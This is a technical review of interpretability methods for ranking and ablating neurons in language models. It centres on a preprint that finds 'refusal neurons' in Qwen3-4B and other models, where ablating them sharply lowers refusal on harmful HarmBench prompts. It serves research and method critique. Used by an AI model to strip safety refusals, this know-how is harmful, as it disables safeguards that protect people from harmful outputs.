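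A component's direct effect can also overstate its total effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined the 45 components of DeepMind's Chinchilla model with the largest direct effects on multiple-choice answers. When the researchers patched these components one at a time, the total effects followed the direct ones "only somewhat", and the top two components had much smaller total effects than direct ones. One reason may be that later layers undo part of what earlier ones write. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds several such corrections on nearly every token in ordinary runs with nothing removed.

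Contributions that oppose the model's final choice are also common. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites a survey of 18 models in which contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as those in favour. Researchers usually identify opposing components by the sign of their direct contribution, as in signed importance. The paper instead measures how an opposing component's total effect changes as other parts of the model are weakened.

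The bias towards direct effects could help explain why the high-scoring neurons sit near the end of the network. The preprint's text places the 50 refusal neurons in layers 29 to 35, counting from 0, although its table of the top 20 includes two from layer 28. For four other behaviours, including factual recall and code generation, all 50 neurons came from layers 34 and 35. Late neurons have the most direct route to the logits, so the score would favour them even if much earlier layers determined the behaviour.

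Larger differences between prompts towards the end of the network would have the same effect. In another of the team's tests on Qwen3-4B, the average difference between the residual streams of paired prompts grew from a length of 0.33 at the first layer to 221 at the last. The list shows where the model writes the difference into its answer, which may not be where it makes the decision.

Indirect effects seem to be small for the refusal neurons on this model, since ablating all 50 changed the projection d_F · h by an amount within 4% of the direct prediction. This is expected because these neurons are near the end of the model, with few layers after them to respond. The result doesn't show whether indirect effects are also small for neurons in earlier layers that the ranking didn't select.

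### The final normalisation

The derivation also left out a step between the residual stream and the logits. Qwen3-4B, like most current models, first divides the final vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a number learned in training, called a gain. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* gives the exact version of the sum. Written for the logit gap, it is

F = (d · embedding + d · attention outputs + d · feed-forward outputs) / ρ

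where ρ is the root mean square of the final vector and d is the behavioural direction with each entry multiplied by its gain. The researchers checked their version against the logits of Qwen3-4B, and it was off by 0.045 on average.

The preprint's printed formula for the coupling omits both the gain and the division by ρ. Omitting the gain can reorder the neurons, because the gain weights some entries of the vector more than others. The division by ρ affects all neurons equally within a single run, but ρ can differ between the two prompts. If the projection is 20 on both prompts and ρ falls from 10 to 8, the gap rises from 2 to 2.5, even though the neurons' scores may all be zero.

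The division also means that a large contribution can have no effect. A neuron that adds a vector pointing exactly along the stream lengthens the stream without turning it, and the normalisation removes the extra length. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a video classifier with similar normalisation. In that classifier, 32–44% of the readout direction lay along the stream and had no effect on the output, so comparing contributions with the whole direction gave credit to some that changed nothing.

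The same reasoning gives a corrected coupling for the logit gap:

corrected coupling = [d · w_n − (d · s)(s · w_n)] / ρ, where s is the final vector scaled to length one

The subtracted term is small if the neuron's output vector is nearly at right angles to the stream, or if the gap is near zero, because d · s is then near zero too. The correction should therefore matter least where "Yes" and "No" are close, and most on prompts that the model refuses very firmly. It takes no extra runs, since the run that recorded the activations also gives the final vector. Trędowicz and colleagues warn that a correction calculated at a single point becomes inaccurate for large contributions. Half of their model's blocks moved the stream by more than about 24% of its length, and they had to average the correction along the way. A single neuron normally moves the stream far less.

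The error caused by normalisation varies between components. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the usual estimate, which holds the scale fixed, with the actual effect of subtracting a component from the final vector. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the estimate was off by 49% of the average effect. When they retrained the model to work without normalisation, the error disappeared. They measured single logits and whole attention heads, so the 49% figure does not carry over to the effect of individual neurons on a logit gap.

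Measuring at a fixed scale seems to work better for individual neurons on the whole. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found no significant difference between the fixed-scale effect and the whole effect for 100 randomly chosen neurons. But for some of six "entropy neurons", the fixed-scale effect was only a small fraction of the whole. Their output vectors barely affect any particular token. Instead, they change the length of the stream, which makes all the logits more or less spread out. The coupling of such a neuron is close to zero, so signed importance would miss it. This matters little if the aim is to explain why the model prefers "No" to "Yes", because rescaling a gap does not reverse its sign. It matters more if a researcher measures success by how much the gap has shrunk, since a neuron could shrink it by making the model less confident about everything.

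*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives a similar direct score for attention heads and states the shortcuts explicitly. It first replaces the normalisation with a linear approximation, then drops the approximation too, treating the vector as if normalisation left it unchanged. The resulting score is biased for heads in early layers. To correct this, the paper suggests a tuned lens, which is trained to translate each layer's vectors into the last layer's terms. Perturbation probing could also use a tuned lens, but it would then require training.

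### The corrected coupling for Gemma

The simple coupling fails on Google's Gemma models. These models normalise the output of each feed-forward layer a second time before adding it to the stream. A neuron's contribution therefore depends on the size of the whole layer's output, which the other neurons also affect. For example, the normalisation divides every neuron's contribution by 50 if the layer's output has a root mean square of 50, and doubles it if the root mean square is 0.5. The coupling is calculated from the raw output vectors, so it does not account for this scaling. Liu, Li and Wu report that it wrongly puts neurons from early layers on the list.

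Their remedy is to measure the coupling by experiment. They raise the neuron's activation by a small amount ε, run the model and read off the gap, and then do the same with the activation lowered by ε:

corrected coupling = [F(a_n + ε) − F(a_n − ε)] / 2ε

They call this the dressed propagator, a term borrowed from physics, and replace c_n with it in the score. It accounts for every normalisation on the way to the logits. They describe it as the exact gradient, although this finite difference only approximates the gradient.

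On Gemma, the score also includes the responses of all later layers, so it measures the neuron's total effect for small changes, while on Qwen it covers only the direct effect. A comparison of the two lists would therefore partly reflect the change of method, and the difference in how late in the network the neurons are would be especially hard to interpret.

The measurement takes two runs per neuron, and the researcher has to repeat it for each prompt because the result depends on the state of the network. For Qwen3-4B, that is 700,416 runs per prompt, or about 11.2 million for 16 prompts. The simple coupling needs 32 runs for the same 16 prompts. Starting each run at the neuron's own layer would perhaps halve the computation. Backpropagation would give the sensitivities of all neurons with a single backward pass per prompt, but avoiding backward passes is one of the method's main attractions.

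Low-precision arithmetic adds to the difficulty. Liu, Li and Wu say that perturbation probing works in bfloat16, a compact number format that many models use. In that format, logits around 20 can only take values 0.125 apart, so a neuron that moves the gap by 0.02 would often appear to do nothing. Detecting its effect would require a larger ε, which makes the approximation worse.

One could use the simple coupling to shortlist, say, 500 neurons and measure only those. That would take a manageable 1,000 runs per prompt and would reveal which early-layer neurons don't belong on the list. But it would miss any neuron that the simple coupling had wrongly left off. The appendix that introduces the correction doesn't specify how many neurons the researchers applied it to.

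A repair that takes less computation is to record how much each layer's second normalisation scales its output during the ordinary run, and to multiply the couplings in that layer by the same factors. Baroni and colleagues note that researchers commonly treat normalisation as a fixed scaling in this way. This repair would need no further runs and would remove the largest distortion, the difference in scale between layers, but it would not account for how a change in one neuron rescales all the others.

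## Choosing between perturbation scores, gradients and activation differences

Signed importance is one of several ways to rank neurons without patching them one at a time. The main alternatives also start from the change Δa in a neuron's activation between the two prompts. Most multiply Δa by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the logit gap F, and they differ mainly in that estimate.

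| Rule | Score of a neuron | Runs per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | Δa | 2 forward |
| Signed importance | c × Δa | 2 forward |
| Attribution patching | g × Δa | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | (average of g over m steps) × Δa | 2 forward, then m forward and m backward |
| RelP | r × Δa | 2 forward, 1 backward |

Here c is the coupling, which comes from the weights. The gradient g is the slope of F with respect to the neuron's activation when all later layers respond. RelP replaces g with a modified slope, r.

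### Activation differences alone

The simplest rule leaves out the logit gap. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, call it contrastive neuron attribution.

1. Run one set of prompts that show the behaviour and another set that don't, and record every neuron's activation at the last token.
2. Subtract each neuron's average over the second set from its average over the first.
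3. Keep the 0.1% of neurons with the largest differences in absolute value.
4. Discard "universal" neurons, which are among the most active 0.1% on at least 80% of a varied collection of prompts.

The rule needs no token sets, so the list doesn't depend on the choice of opening word, unlike the list from signed importance. It doesn't need matched pairs of prompts either. For their main refusal test, Herring and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts.

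The drawback is that neurons like D in the earlier example, which react strongly but barely affect the answer, rank highest. Liu, Li and Wu report that when they ranked neurons by the size of Δa alone, ablating 50 of them was less effective than ablating 10. They explain that some of the additional neurons pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

Even so, ablating the neurons Herring and colleagues selected lowered the refusal rate in all eight instruction-tuned models they tested, by 36% to 98%. Their lists are longer, which may help. On Qwen3-4B, 0.1% of the neurons would be about 350, seven times as many as Liu, Li and Wu keep. Herring and colleagues compared their method with steering the residual stream, not with another way of ranking neurons, so their results don't show how many of the selected neurons were needed.

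Their neurons also cluster in roughly the last 10% of layers. Signed importance favours late neurons because it counts only direct effects, but a rule without any coupling selects neurons in similar layers. The score is therefore probably not the only reason the refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B are in late layers, although activations may also differ more between prompts there.

### Attribution patching and the direct path

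Patching each neuron's activation from the altered prompt into the original run, one neuron at a time, quickly becomes impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects together:

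F(with the neuron patched) − F(original) ≈ g × Δa

This treats F as a straight line near the original activation. One backward pass gives the slope g for every neuron at every position.

The slope covers both the neuron's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers. If one ignores the final normalisation, the direct part is the coupling c, so

g × Δa = c × Δa + (indirect slope) × Δa

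Signed importance is therefore attribution patching with all later layers held fixed. Code for attribution patching could be adapted to compute it by blocking the gradient through those layers. The last feed-forward layer has no later layers, so the two scores agree for its neurons, apart from the normalisation. Eight of the top 20 refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B are in that layer.

For other neurons, the indirect part can matter a lot. Kramár and colleagues compared direct and total effects in Pythia-12B, an open research model, on a pair of prompts about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77, so signed importance would often be roughly right. But they highlight two neurons whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, so signed importance would greatly overrate both. A third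 neuron had an important total effect but no direct effect, so its signed importance would be zero.

Attribution patching can also misrank such neurons. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the total comes out as 0.02 and the neuron drops far down the list. Kramár and colleagues address this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the results. This disrupts the cancellation but takes 36 backward passes per prompt on a 36-layer model.

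Attribution patching can also score neurons at earlier tokens, such as "London" in the middle of the prompt, which signed importance can't do. This requires the two prompts to line up token by token, as the London and Paris versions should. An English question and its Chinese translation don't line up, so it is simpler to compare only their last tokens.

On Gemma, the two methods are nearly the same, because the corrected coupling that Liu, Li and Wu use there estimates the gradient g.

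### Integrated gradients and RelP

The slope at one point can give a poor estimate of a neuron's effect when F does not change linearly with the neuron's activation. For example, suppose F rises by 2 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays level. The activation is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching the neuron would lower F by 2, but the slope at 4 is zero, so attribution patching gives a score of zero.

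Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope over the path between the two activations. In the example, the slope is 2 over a quarter of the path and zero over the rest, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of −4 gives the correct −2. In practice, researchers average over a limited number of steps. With ten equal steps, of which two fall on the rising part, the result is −1.6. More steps give a better estimate but take more backward passes.

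RelP, short for relevance patching, changes the backward pass instead. It borrows its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its parts. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, treat several parts of the calculation as constants at their values on the original prompt:

- the number by which each normalisation divides
- the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws from the others
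- the curved factor in activation functions such as Swish

They also halve the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals, as in gated neurons. Otherwise both signals would get full credit for the product. If the signals are 2 and 3, gradient times input assigns 6 to each, or 12 in total, when the product is 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of sentences in which a model has to work out who received an object. For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of actual patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also did better on the other models, although the improvement for attention outputs was smaller.

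The figure of 0.006 is for whole layer outputs. Patching changes these much more than it changes a single neuron, so a linear approximation is more likely to be inaccurate. The method can still be useful for neurons. When Kramár and colleagues tested individual neurons in Pythia models, attribution patching found the important ones with fewer runs than any alternative they tried except their own improved version.

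Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual neurons in their study of subject-verb agreement. RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost all settings and used one backward pass instead of ten.

RelP also handles the final normalisation much as signed importance does. It treats the divisor as a constant, so its direct part is the coupling with the normalisation's gain and scale included. The main difference is that RelP also includes the neuron's influence through later layers.

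Another option is to train the ranking, which takes more compute. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, start with equal scores for all components. At each training step, they choose a random number k and largely replace the activations of components outside the top k with those from the altered prompt. They then adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Their method leads the official leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test for methods of this kind, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Liu, Li and Wu report no result on that benchmark, which would be a good way to compare signed importance with other methods.

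### Whether gradients ignore the task

Gradient-based attribution depends on the tokens that the researcher chose, because g is the gradient of F, and F depends on those tokens. Liu, Li and Wu call the method "task-agnostic", meaning that it finds neurons that matter to the output whatever the behaviour, but this can't be right as a general description. They write in the preprint that the coupling c, which is the direct part of g, depends on the chosen tokens.

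The complaint is valid for gradient scores that use only the original prompt, such as g multiplied by the neuron's activation there. In the earlier example, such a score would rank neuron E first, although E doesn't help explain why the two answers differ. Signed importance and attribution patching both give E a score of zero because its Δa is zero. The useful distinction is therefore whether a score compares two prompts or uses only one.

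Gradient-based scores can find neurons with quite specific roles from a single prompt. Arora and colleagues used RelP on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. When they suppressed the neurons associated with Texas, the model still named state capitals, but of other states.

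The preprint compares the methods only on refusal, so it can't show whether ranking by gradient selects the same neurons for every task. A direct test of the claim would be to rank neurons by gradient for both refusal and sycophancy and count how many appear on both lists.

### How much computation the scores take

The preprint also contrasts its low cost with that of patching every component separately. The contrast is accurate, but attribution patching avoids the separate runs too. For 16 prompt pairs on Qwen3-4B, the methods compare roughly as follows, counting a backward pass as two forward passes:

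| Method | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|
| Signed importance | 32 |
| Attribution patching or RelP | 64 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | about 1,000 |
| Patching each neuron | about 5.6 million |

Signed importance therefore needs half the computation of attribution patching, which already needs little. The overall design of a fast ranking followed by causal tests is not new either. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues recommended using attribution patching as a first filter, then actually patching the top-ranked neurons.

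Forward-only scoring has a more convincing advantage in memory use. Liu, Li and Wu say that gradient methods need 32-bit numbers and about three times as much memory. They estimate that a model with 72 billion parameters would need 2 GPUs for perturbation probing and at least 11 for integrated gradients. The figure of 11 matches 4 bytes per parameter, tripled, then divided across GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

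That estimate seems pessimistic. Developers routinely run backward passes in 16-bit formats when training models. Ranking neurons requires gradients for the activations but not for the weights, so a backward pass on a short prompt should need fairly little extra memory. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) computed integrated gradients for models of up to 12 billion parameters on one 80-gigabyte A100, in under 15 minutes per model.

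### The comparison on six models

Liu, Li and Wu tested signed importance against three gradient scores: g alone, g times the activation, and integrated gradients with 20 steps. They ablated the top 10 or top 50 neurons from each ranking and measured the change in the refusal gap. Parts of the paper mention five models, but the results cover six. The table below gives the best of the three gradient scores in each case. Negative numbers mean the gap shrank, as intended.

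| Model | Best gradient score, 10 neurons | Signed importance, 10 neurons | Best gradient score, 50 neurons | Signed importance, 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −2.1% (integrated) | +4.5% | −31.6% (g alone) | −29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | −40.7% (integrated) | −56.2% | −51.7% (g alone) | −61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −31.5% (integrated) | −26.4% | −63.0% (integrated) | −56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −48.5% (integrated) | −50.7% | −64.1% (integrated) | −58.0% |
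| Llama-3.2-3B | −18.7% (g alone) | +3.6% | −49.4% (integrated) | −33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −25.2% (g × activation) | −10.7% | −43.4% (integrated) | −30.2% |

Signed importance has a clear lead only on Qwen3-4B, the model the team used for most of its work. With 50 neurons, integrated gradients does best on four models, and Qwen3.5-2B is close to a tie. The preprint's claim that perturbation probing outperformed gradient methods on Qwen models is too strong, because with 50 neurons it did so on only one of the four Qwen models.

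Choosing the best of three gradient scores after seeing the results favours the gradient methods, because signed importance is a single score. Averaged over the six models, integrated gradients reduced the gap by 23.4% with 10 neurons and 47.9% with 50, compared with 22.7% and 44.9% for signed importance. Differences of two or three points mean little here, because the results have no confidence intervals and the preprint elsewhere reports 64% rather than 61% for the same 50 neurons on Qwen3-4B. On this evidence, signed importance works about as well on average as integrated gradients, which needs about 30 times as much computation.

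The comparison leaves out the most relevant alternative methods. None of the three gradient scores is described as multiplying g by the change between the two prompts, as attribution patching does. RelP, public since August 2025, is also missing. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the lead on Qwen3-4B comes from ignoring later layers or from comparing two prompts.

Ablation may also be a slightly unfair test of signed importance, because a neuron's score can differ widely from the effect of removing it, as it does for neurons C and E. Multiplying g by the activation estimates the effect of ablation more directly.

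This mismatch could explain why ablating the top 10 neurons raised the gap on two models. Suppose a neuron contributes −1 to the gap on the original prompt and −3 on the altered one. Its score is −2, which puts it high on the list, but removing it from the original run raises the gap by 1. Ranking by absolute value can cause the same problem by including neurons that opposed the overall change.

Gradient scores had larger failures of this kind. On Qwen3.5-2B, ablating the top 10 neurons raised the gap by 31.6% when they were ranked by g alone, and by 13.4% when they were ranked by g times the activation. On Llama-3.2-3B, g times the activation raised it by 15.1% and integrated gradients by 4.5%. Liu, Li and Wu claim that signed importance avoids the problem on Qwen3.5-2B because it separates neurons that push from those that pull, but their own result for it on that model, a 4.5% increase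 in the gap, contradicts this.

It is hard to predict which ranking will work best on a new model. The preprint uses an FFN/Skip ratio to measure how much the last feed-forward layer contributes. In one place it links a higher ratio to a greater advantage for perturbation probing, but elsewhere it says the ratio doesn't determine which method wins. The results fit the second statement better. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest ratio, 1.06, yet integrated gradients outperformed perturbation probing on it with both 10 and 50 neurons. The preprint also gives two ratios for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.22 in the text and 0.36 in the table. Eswar and colleagues also found that the best attribution method differed between Llama and Qwen, so it seems wise to test more than one method on each model.

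### Which ranking to use

Forward-only scoring is useful when backward passes are impractical. Many programs that run models in compressed 4-bit formats only support forward passes, and a large model may leave no spare memory for a backward pass. If the behaviour has a clear first token, signed importance is a better starting point than the raw activation difference, because including the coupling takes almost no extra work. If no single token represents the behaviour, the activation difference is the more natural choice, though it will probably produce a longer list with more irrelevant neurons.

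When backward passes are available, it makes sense to compute two rankings:

1. Run both versions of each prompt and calculate signed importance.
2. Add one backward pass per prompt and calculate attribution patching or RelP scores from the same activation changes.
3. Ablate several numbers of neurons from each list, such as the top 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200, on prompts that played no part in the ranking.
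4. Prefer the list that lowers the gap more, provided that the model still writes normally.

With 16 prompts, the second ranking adds 16 backward passes and 80 ablation runs, which takes minutes on a small model. Testing several list lengths is important because a short list can mislead. On Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the top 10 neurons by signed importance raised the gap slightly, while ablating the top 50 lowered it by a third.

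A neuron that ranks highly only by attribution patching probably acts through later layers, while one that ranks highly only by signed importance may have a direct effect that later layers undo. Patching a few neurons of each kind would show whether these explanations are right. Little overlap between the two lists doesn't prove that either is wrong, since Eswar and colleagues found that different attribution methods could produce the same behaviour through largely separate sets of weights.

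Testing the top-ranked neurons can identify those ranked too high, but it can't find important ones that the ranking missed. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the remaining neurons and comparing the results with and without each neuron. If the neurons' effects are roughly additive, this comparison gives an upper limit on how much any missed neuron could matter.

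## Ablation: measuring how much the neurons matter

A ranking only estimates what each neuron contributes. To measure how much a behaviour depends on the top-ranked neurons, a researcher removes them, runs the same prompts again and sees how far the logit gap falls. The result also depends on the prompts, how many neurons the researcher removes at once, and what replaces them.

### What to put in a neuron's place

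The network always needs some number for a neuron's activation, so removing a neuron means choosing a replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several choices:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation copies it from another prompt, chosen at random.
- Optimal ablation, their own proposal, uses the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to those of the intact model.

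Liu, Li and Wu use zero ablation. They set the neuron's output vector to zero, which has the same effect as setting its activation to zero at every token.

The five invented neurons from the scoring example show how much the choice of replacement matters. The table gives the direct change in the gap on the original London prompt for three replacements. The mean is the neuron's average activation on the London and Paris prompts.

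| Neuron | Zero | Mean | Value from the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| B | −1.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| D | +0.02 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| E | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing a neuron has the effect predicted earlier for removal, and substituting its value from the altered prompt reproduces the neuron's score. Mean ablation removes only the difference between the neuron's value on this prompt and its average, so it leaves E's large contribution in place. If effects were purely additive, resampling would give the same result on average as mean ablation over the same prompts, but would vary more from run to run.

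*Every Ablation Is a Dose* places all these replacements on one scale:

dose = 2(m − v) / Δa

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and Δa is the difference between them. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it the value from the altered prompt. Zeroing neuron A is a dose of −1.67, which pushes it further than the altered prompt does. Zeroing C is a dose of 1, which leaves it unchanged. Zeroing D is a dose of 1.25, which moves it away from its value on the altered prompt. Zeroing 50 neurons therefore gives them different doses, which also vary from prompt to prompt.

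Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which removes the information that the component carried, from spoofing, which replaces it with false information, such as a value that leads later layers to treat London as the right answer. Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and can't do better than the best constant.

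In one test, GPT-2 Small had to work out who received an object. For the median attention head or feed-forward layer, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from zero ablation was therefore due to spoofing. Spoofing may account for a smaller share of the damage when the target is a single neuron, because ablating one neuron disturbs the network much less than ablating a whole head or layer.

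In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found smaller differences between zero and mean ablation. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, its next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 48% with zero ablation, 50% with mean ablation and 18–27% with resampling. Their resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which probably made them more disruptive than values from similar prompts. They did not test feed-forward neurons, so the best replacement for a gated neuron is still an open question.

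Optimal ablation requires training, which perturbation probing is meant to avoid. Mean ablation over the paired prompts would be an easy check, since the ranking step has already recorded the activations. If mean ablation reduces the gap much less than zeroing does, much of the reported effect comes from what the neurons contribute on both prompts, or from the disturbance that zeroing causes.

### Effect size

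Liu, Li and Wu report the ablation effect as a share of the original gap:

effect = (gap after ablation − gap before) / gap before

If the gap for the London prompt falls from 1.24 to 0.62, the effect is −50%. At −100% the two token sets score equally, and below −100% the other answer scores higher.

A report should give the raw gaps as well as the percentage drops, because a percentage is hard to interpret without the size of the original gap. A fall of 1 is 81% of a gap of 1.24 but only 6% of a gap of 16, which is roughly the refusal gap that the team measured on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. A 60% drop from 16 leaves 6.4, still a strong preference for refusing.

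Averaging percentages over prompts can also be misleading, because a small initial gap can produce a huge percentage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, had this problem when they expressed changes as fractions of a component's direct effect and often got extreme values they couldn't interpret. Suppose two prompts have gaps of 10 and 0.1, and ablation lowers each by 1. The percentage changes are −10% and −1,000%, which average −505%, but the total change divided by the total gap is about −20%. If a prompt starts with a negative gap, the sign of its percentage is also reversed.

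The effect also needs an interval. On 200 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, removing 50 neurons from Qwen3-4B lowered the refusal gap by 56.6%, with a 95% interval of 52.8% to 60.4%. Such an interval covers the variation between prompts. It doesn't cover the choice of neurons, of replacement value or of how to calculate the gap, and these can matter more. The preprint gives four results for removing 50 neurons from this model:

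| Drop in the gap | Prompts or measure |
|---|---|
| 64% | the 16 prompts used to find the neurons |
| 61% | the comparison across models and ranking methods |
| 56.6% | 200 held-out HarmBench prompts |
| 49.2% | the same 16 prompts, with the "max-pooled" gap |

Liu, Li and Wu attribute the spread of the first three figures to the prompts. The fall from 64% to 56.6% on new prompts is reassuringly small, since neurons selected on 16 prompts could easily have done much worse on others. The 49.2% figure is further from 64% even though the prompts are the same, which suggests that the method of calculating the gap matters more here than the change of prompts.

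### Reading a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots the effect against the number of neurons removed, in ranked order. A steep start means the top-ranked neurons account for most of the effect. Where the curve flattens, removing more neurons adds little to the effect.

Liu, Li and Wu estimated that Qwen3-4B has about 37 refusal neurons from a curve with 15 points, measured on the same 16 prompts they used to rank the neurons. The effect per neuron was greatest when they removed two neurons, at 7.0% each. An S-shaped curve fits the points closely (R² = 0.98), but this is weak evidence for the number 37. Each point includes all the neurons removed at the previous points, so most such curves rise fairly smoothly and an S shape will fit them well.

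The curve for the 200 HarmBench prompts is more useful because these prompts were not used in the selection. The last column, calculated from the other results, shows how much each additional neuron contributed.

| Neurons removed | Drop in the gap | 95% interval | Percentage points per additional neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.2–3.3% | 0.18 |
| 20 | 39.7% | 36.3–43.0% | 3.8 |
| 50 | 56.6% | 52.8–60.4% | 0.56 |
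| 100 | 64.3% | 60.1–68.5% | 0.15 |
| 200 | 71.3% | 66.9–75.7% | 0.07 |

The curve bends somewhere between 20 and 50 neurons, which is compatible with 37, but removing 200 neurons instead of 50 lowers the gap by another 15 points. In a separate test on the 16 original prompts, removing 1,000 neurons lowered the gap by 120%, which reversed its sign. So 37 is the point after which each additional neuron adds little, but refusal on this model may depend on more neurons than that.

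The 1.8% for ten neurons is hard to reconcile with the rest of the preprint. In the comparison with gradient methods, removing ten neurons from the same model lowered the gap by 56.2%. The different prompts are unlikely to explain the discrepancy on their own, because the two experiments roughly agree for 50 neurons. The 1.8% also fits badly with the published scores, because the first ten neurons hold 72% of the top 20's total score but account for only 1.8 of the 39.7 points.

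The two experiments may have used different lists of neurons, or some of the top ten may cancel one another's effects on HarmBench prompts. Testing both lists on both sets of prompts would show which explanation is right. Until then, neither figure can safely support claims about what ten neurons can do in this model. The table's caption also reports a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁹ for every drop, but the table gives larger values for ten neurons (0.026) and twenty (7.2 × 10⁻⁵⁹).

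### Predicted and measured effects

If neurons act directly and independently, the sum of −c × a over the removed neurons should predict the total effect of removing them. Liu, Li and Wu tested this on Qwen3-4B, again with the 16 original prompts, by comparing the prediction with the change in the projection d_F · h. This projection is the version of the gap before the final normalisation, and it is not in logit units.

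| Neurons removed | Predicted change in projection | Measured change | Drop in the logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −38.5 | −37.9 | 49.2% |
| 200 | −53.5 | −56.9 | 56.1% |
| 1,000 | −61.4 | −66.1 | 120.5% |

For 50 neurons, the average prediction was within 2% of the average measurement. Predictions and measurements had a correlation of 0.97 across the 16 prompts, so the predicted effect was generally larger for the prompts that the ablation affected more. Such agreement is likely because the neurons are late in the model, but the prediction could still have failed because most of the top 20 are before the last layer.

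The close match in the first two columns is for the projection and doesn't extend to the gap, which is the measure of the behaviour. Going from 50 to 200 neurons lowered the projection by a further 19 and the gap by 7 percentage points. Going from 200 to 1,000 lowered the projection by 9 more, but the gap fell by 64 points. The final normalisation may be partly responsible, since removing many neurons changes the length of the vector that it rescales. With a max-pooled gap, a different token can also become the highest in its set.

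On Llama-3.2-3B, the measured fall in the projection exceeded the prediction by 11% when 50 neurons were removed, 22% for 200 and 37% for 1,000. Liu, Li and Wu attribute the excess to higher-order terms, meaning effects that appear only when several neurons change together. It may also arise because they removed the neurons at every token, while the prediction covers only the last one. Removing 1,000 neurons also degraded about half of the model's replies, so some of the fall probably reflects general damage.

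The preprint is inconsistent about the gap on this model too. It gives the drop for 50 neurons as 47% in the test of the prediction, 39% in the comparison of model families and 33.7% in the comparison of ranking methods.

### Whether the effects add up

Adding up single-neuron effects makes sense only if removing one neuron doesn't change what another contributes. Liu, Li and Wu test this by removing neurons i and j separately and then together:

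ε = |ΔF(i and j) − ΔF(i) − ΔF(j)| / |ΔF(i and j)|

If each neuron lowers the gap by 1.0 alone and the pair lowers it by 2.1, ε is 0.1 / 2.1, or about 0.05.

Two neurons in the same layer don't influence each other, so their contributions to the residual stream add exactly. But later layers and the final normalisation are nonlinear, so the effect on the gap of ablating both neurons can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The preprint's conclusion that the effects on the gap also add exactly therefore doesn't hold in general.

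Neurons in different layers can also affect each other directly. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, found that each feed-forward neuron's activation depends largely on a small set of earlier neurons and attention outputs, and more strongly on those in neighbouring layers. Most pairs of neurons should therefore interact very little and a few quite strongly, and an average over pairs can hide this difference.

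Liu, Li and Wu tested every pair among the top 15 neurons. They report 105 pairs across four models in one place and 105 pairs on each model in another. The second is more plausible because 15 neurons form 105 pairs.

| Model | Average effect of one neuron | ε, same layer | ε, different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.559 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
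| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.028 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

The Qwen3-4B results support additivity for pairs, and the Llama results show the expected contrast between pairs in the same layer and pairs in different layers. The last two rows are inconclusive, as the team acknowledges. When single effects are as small as the noise, ε can take almost any value. For example, if two neurons each lower the gap by 0.03 and their effects add perfectly, but measurement error turns the results into 0.01 for each alone and 0.08 for both together, ε is 0.75.

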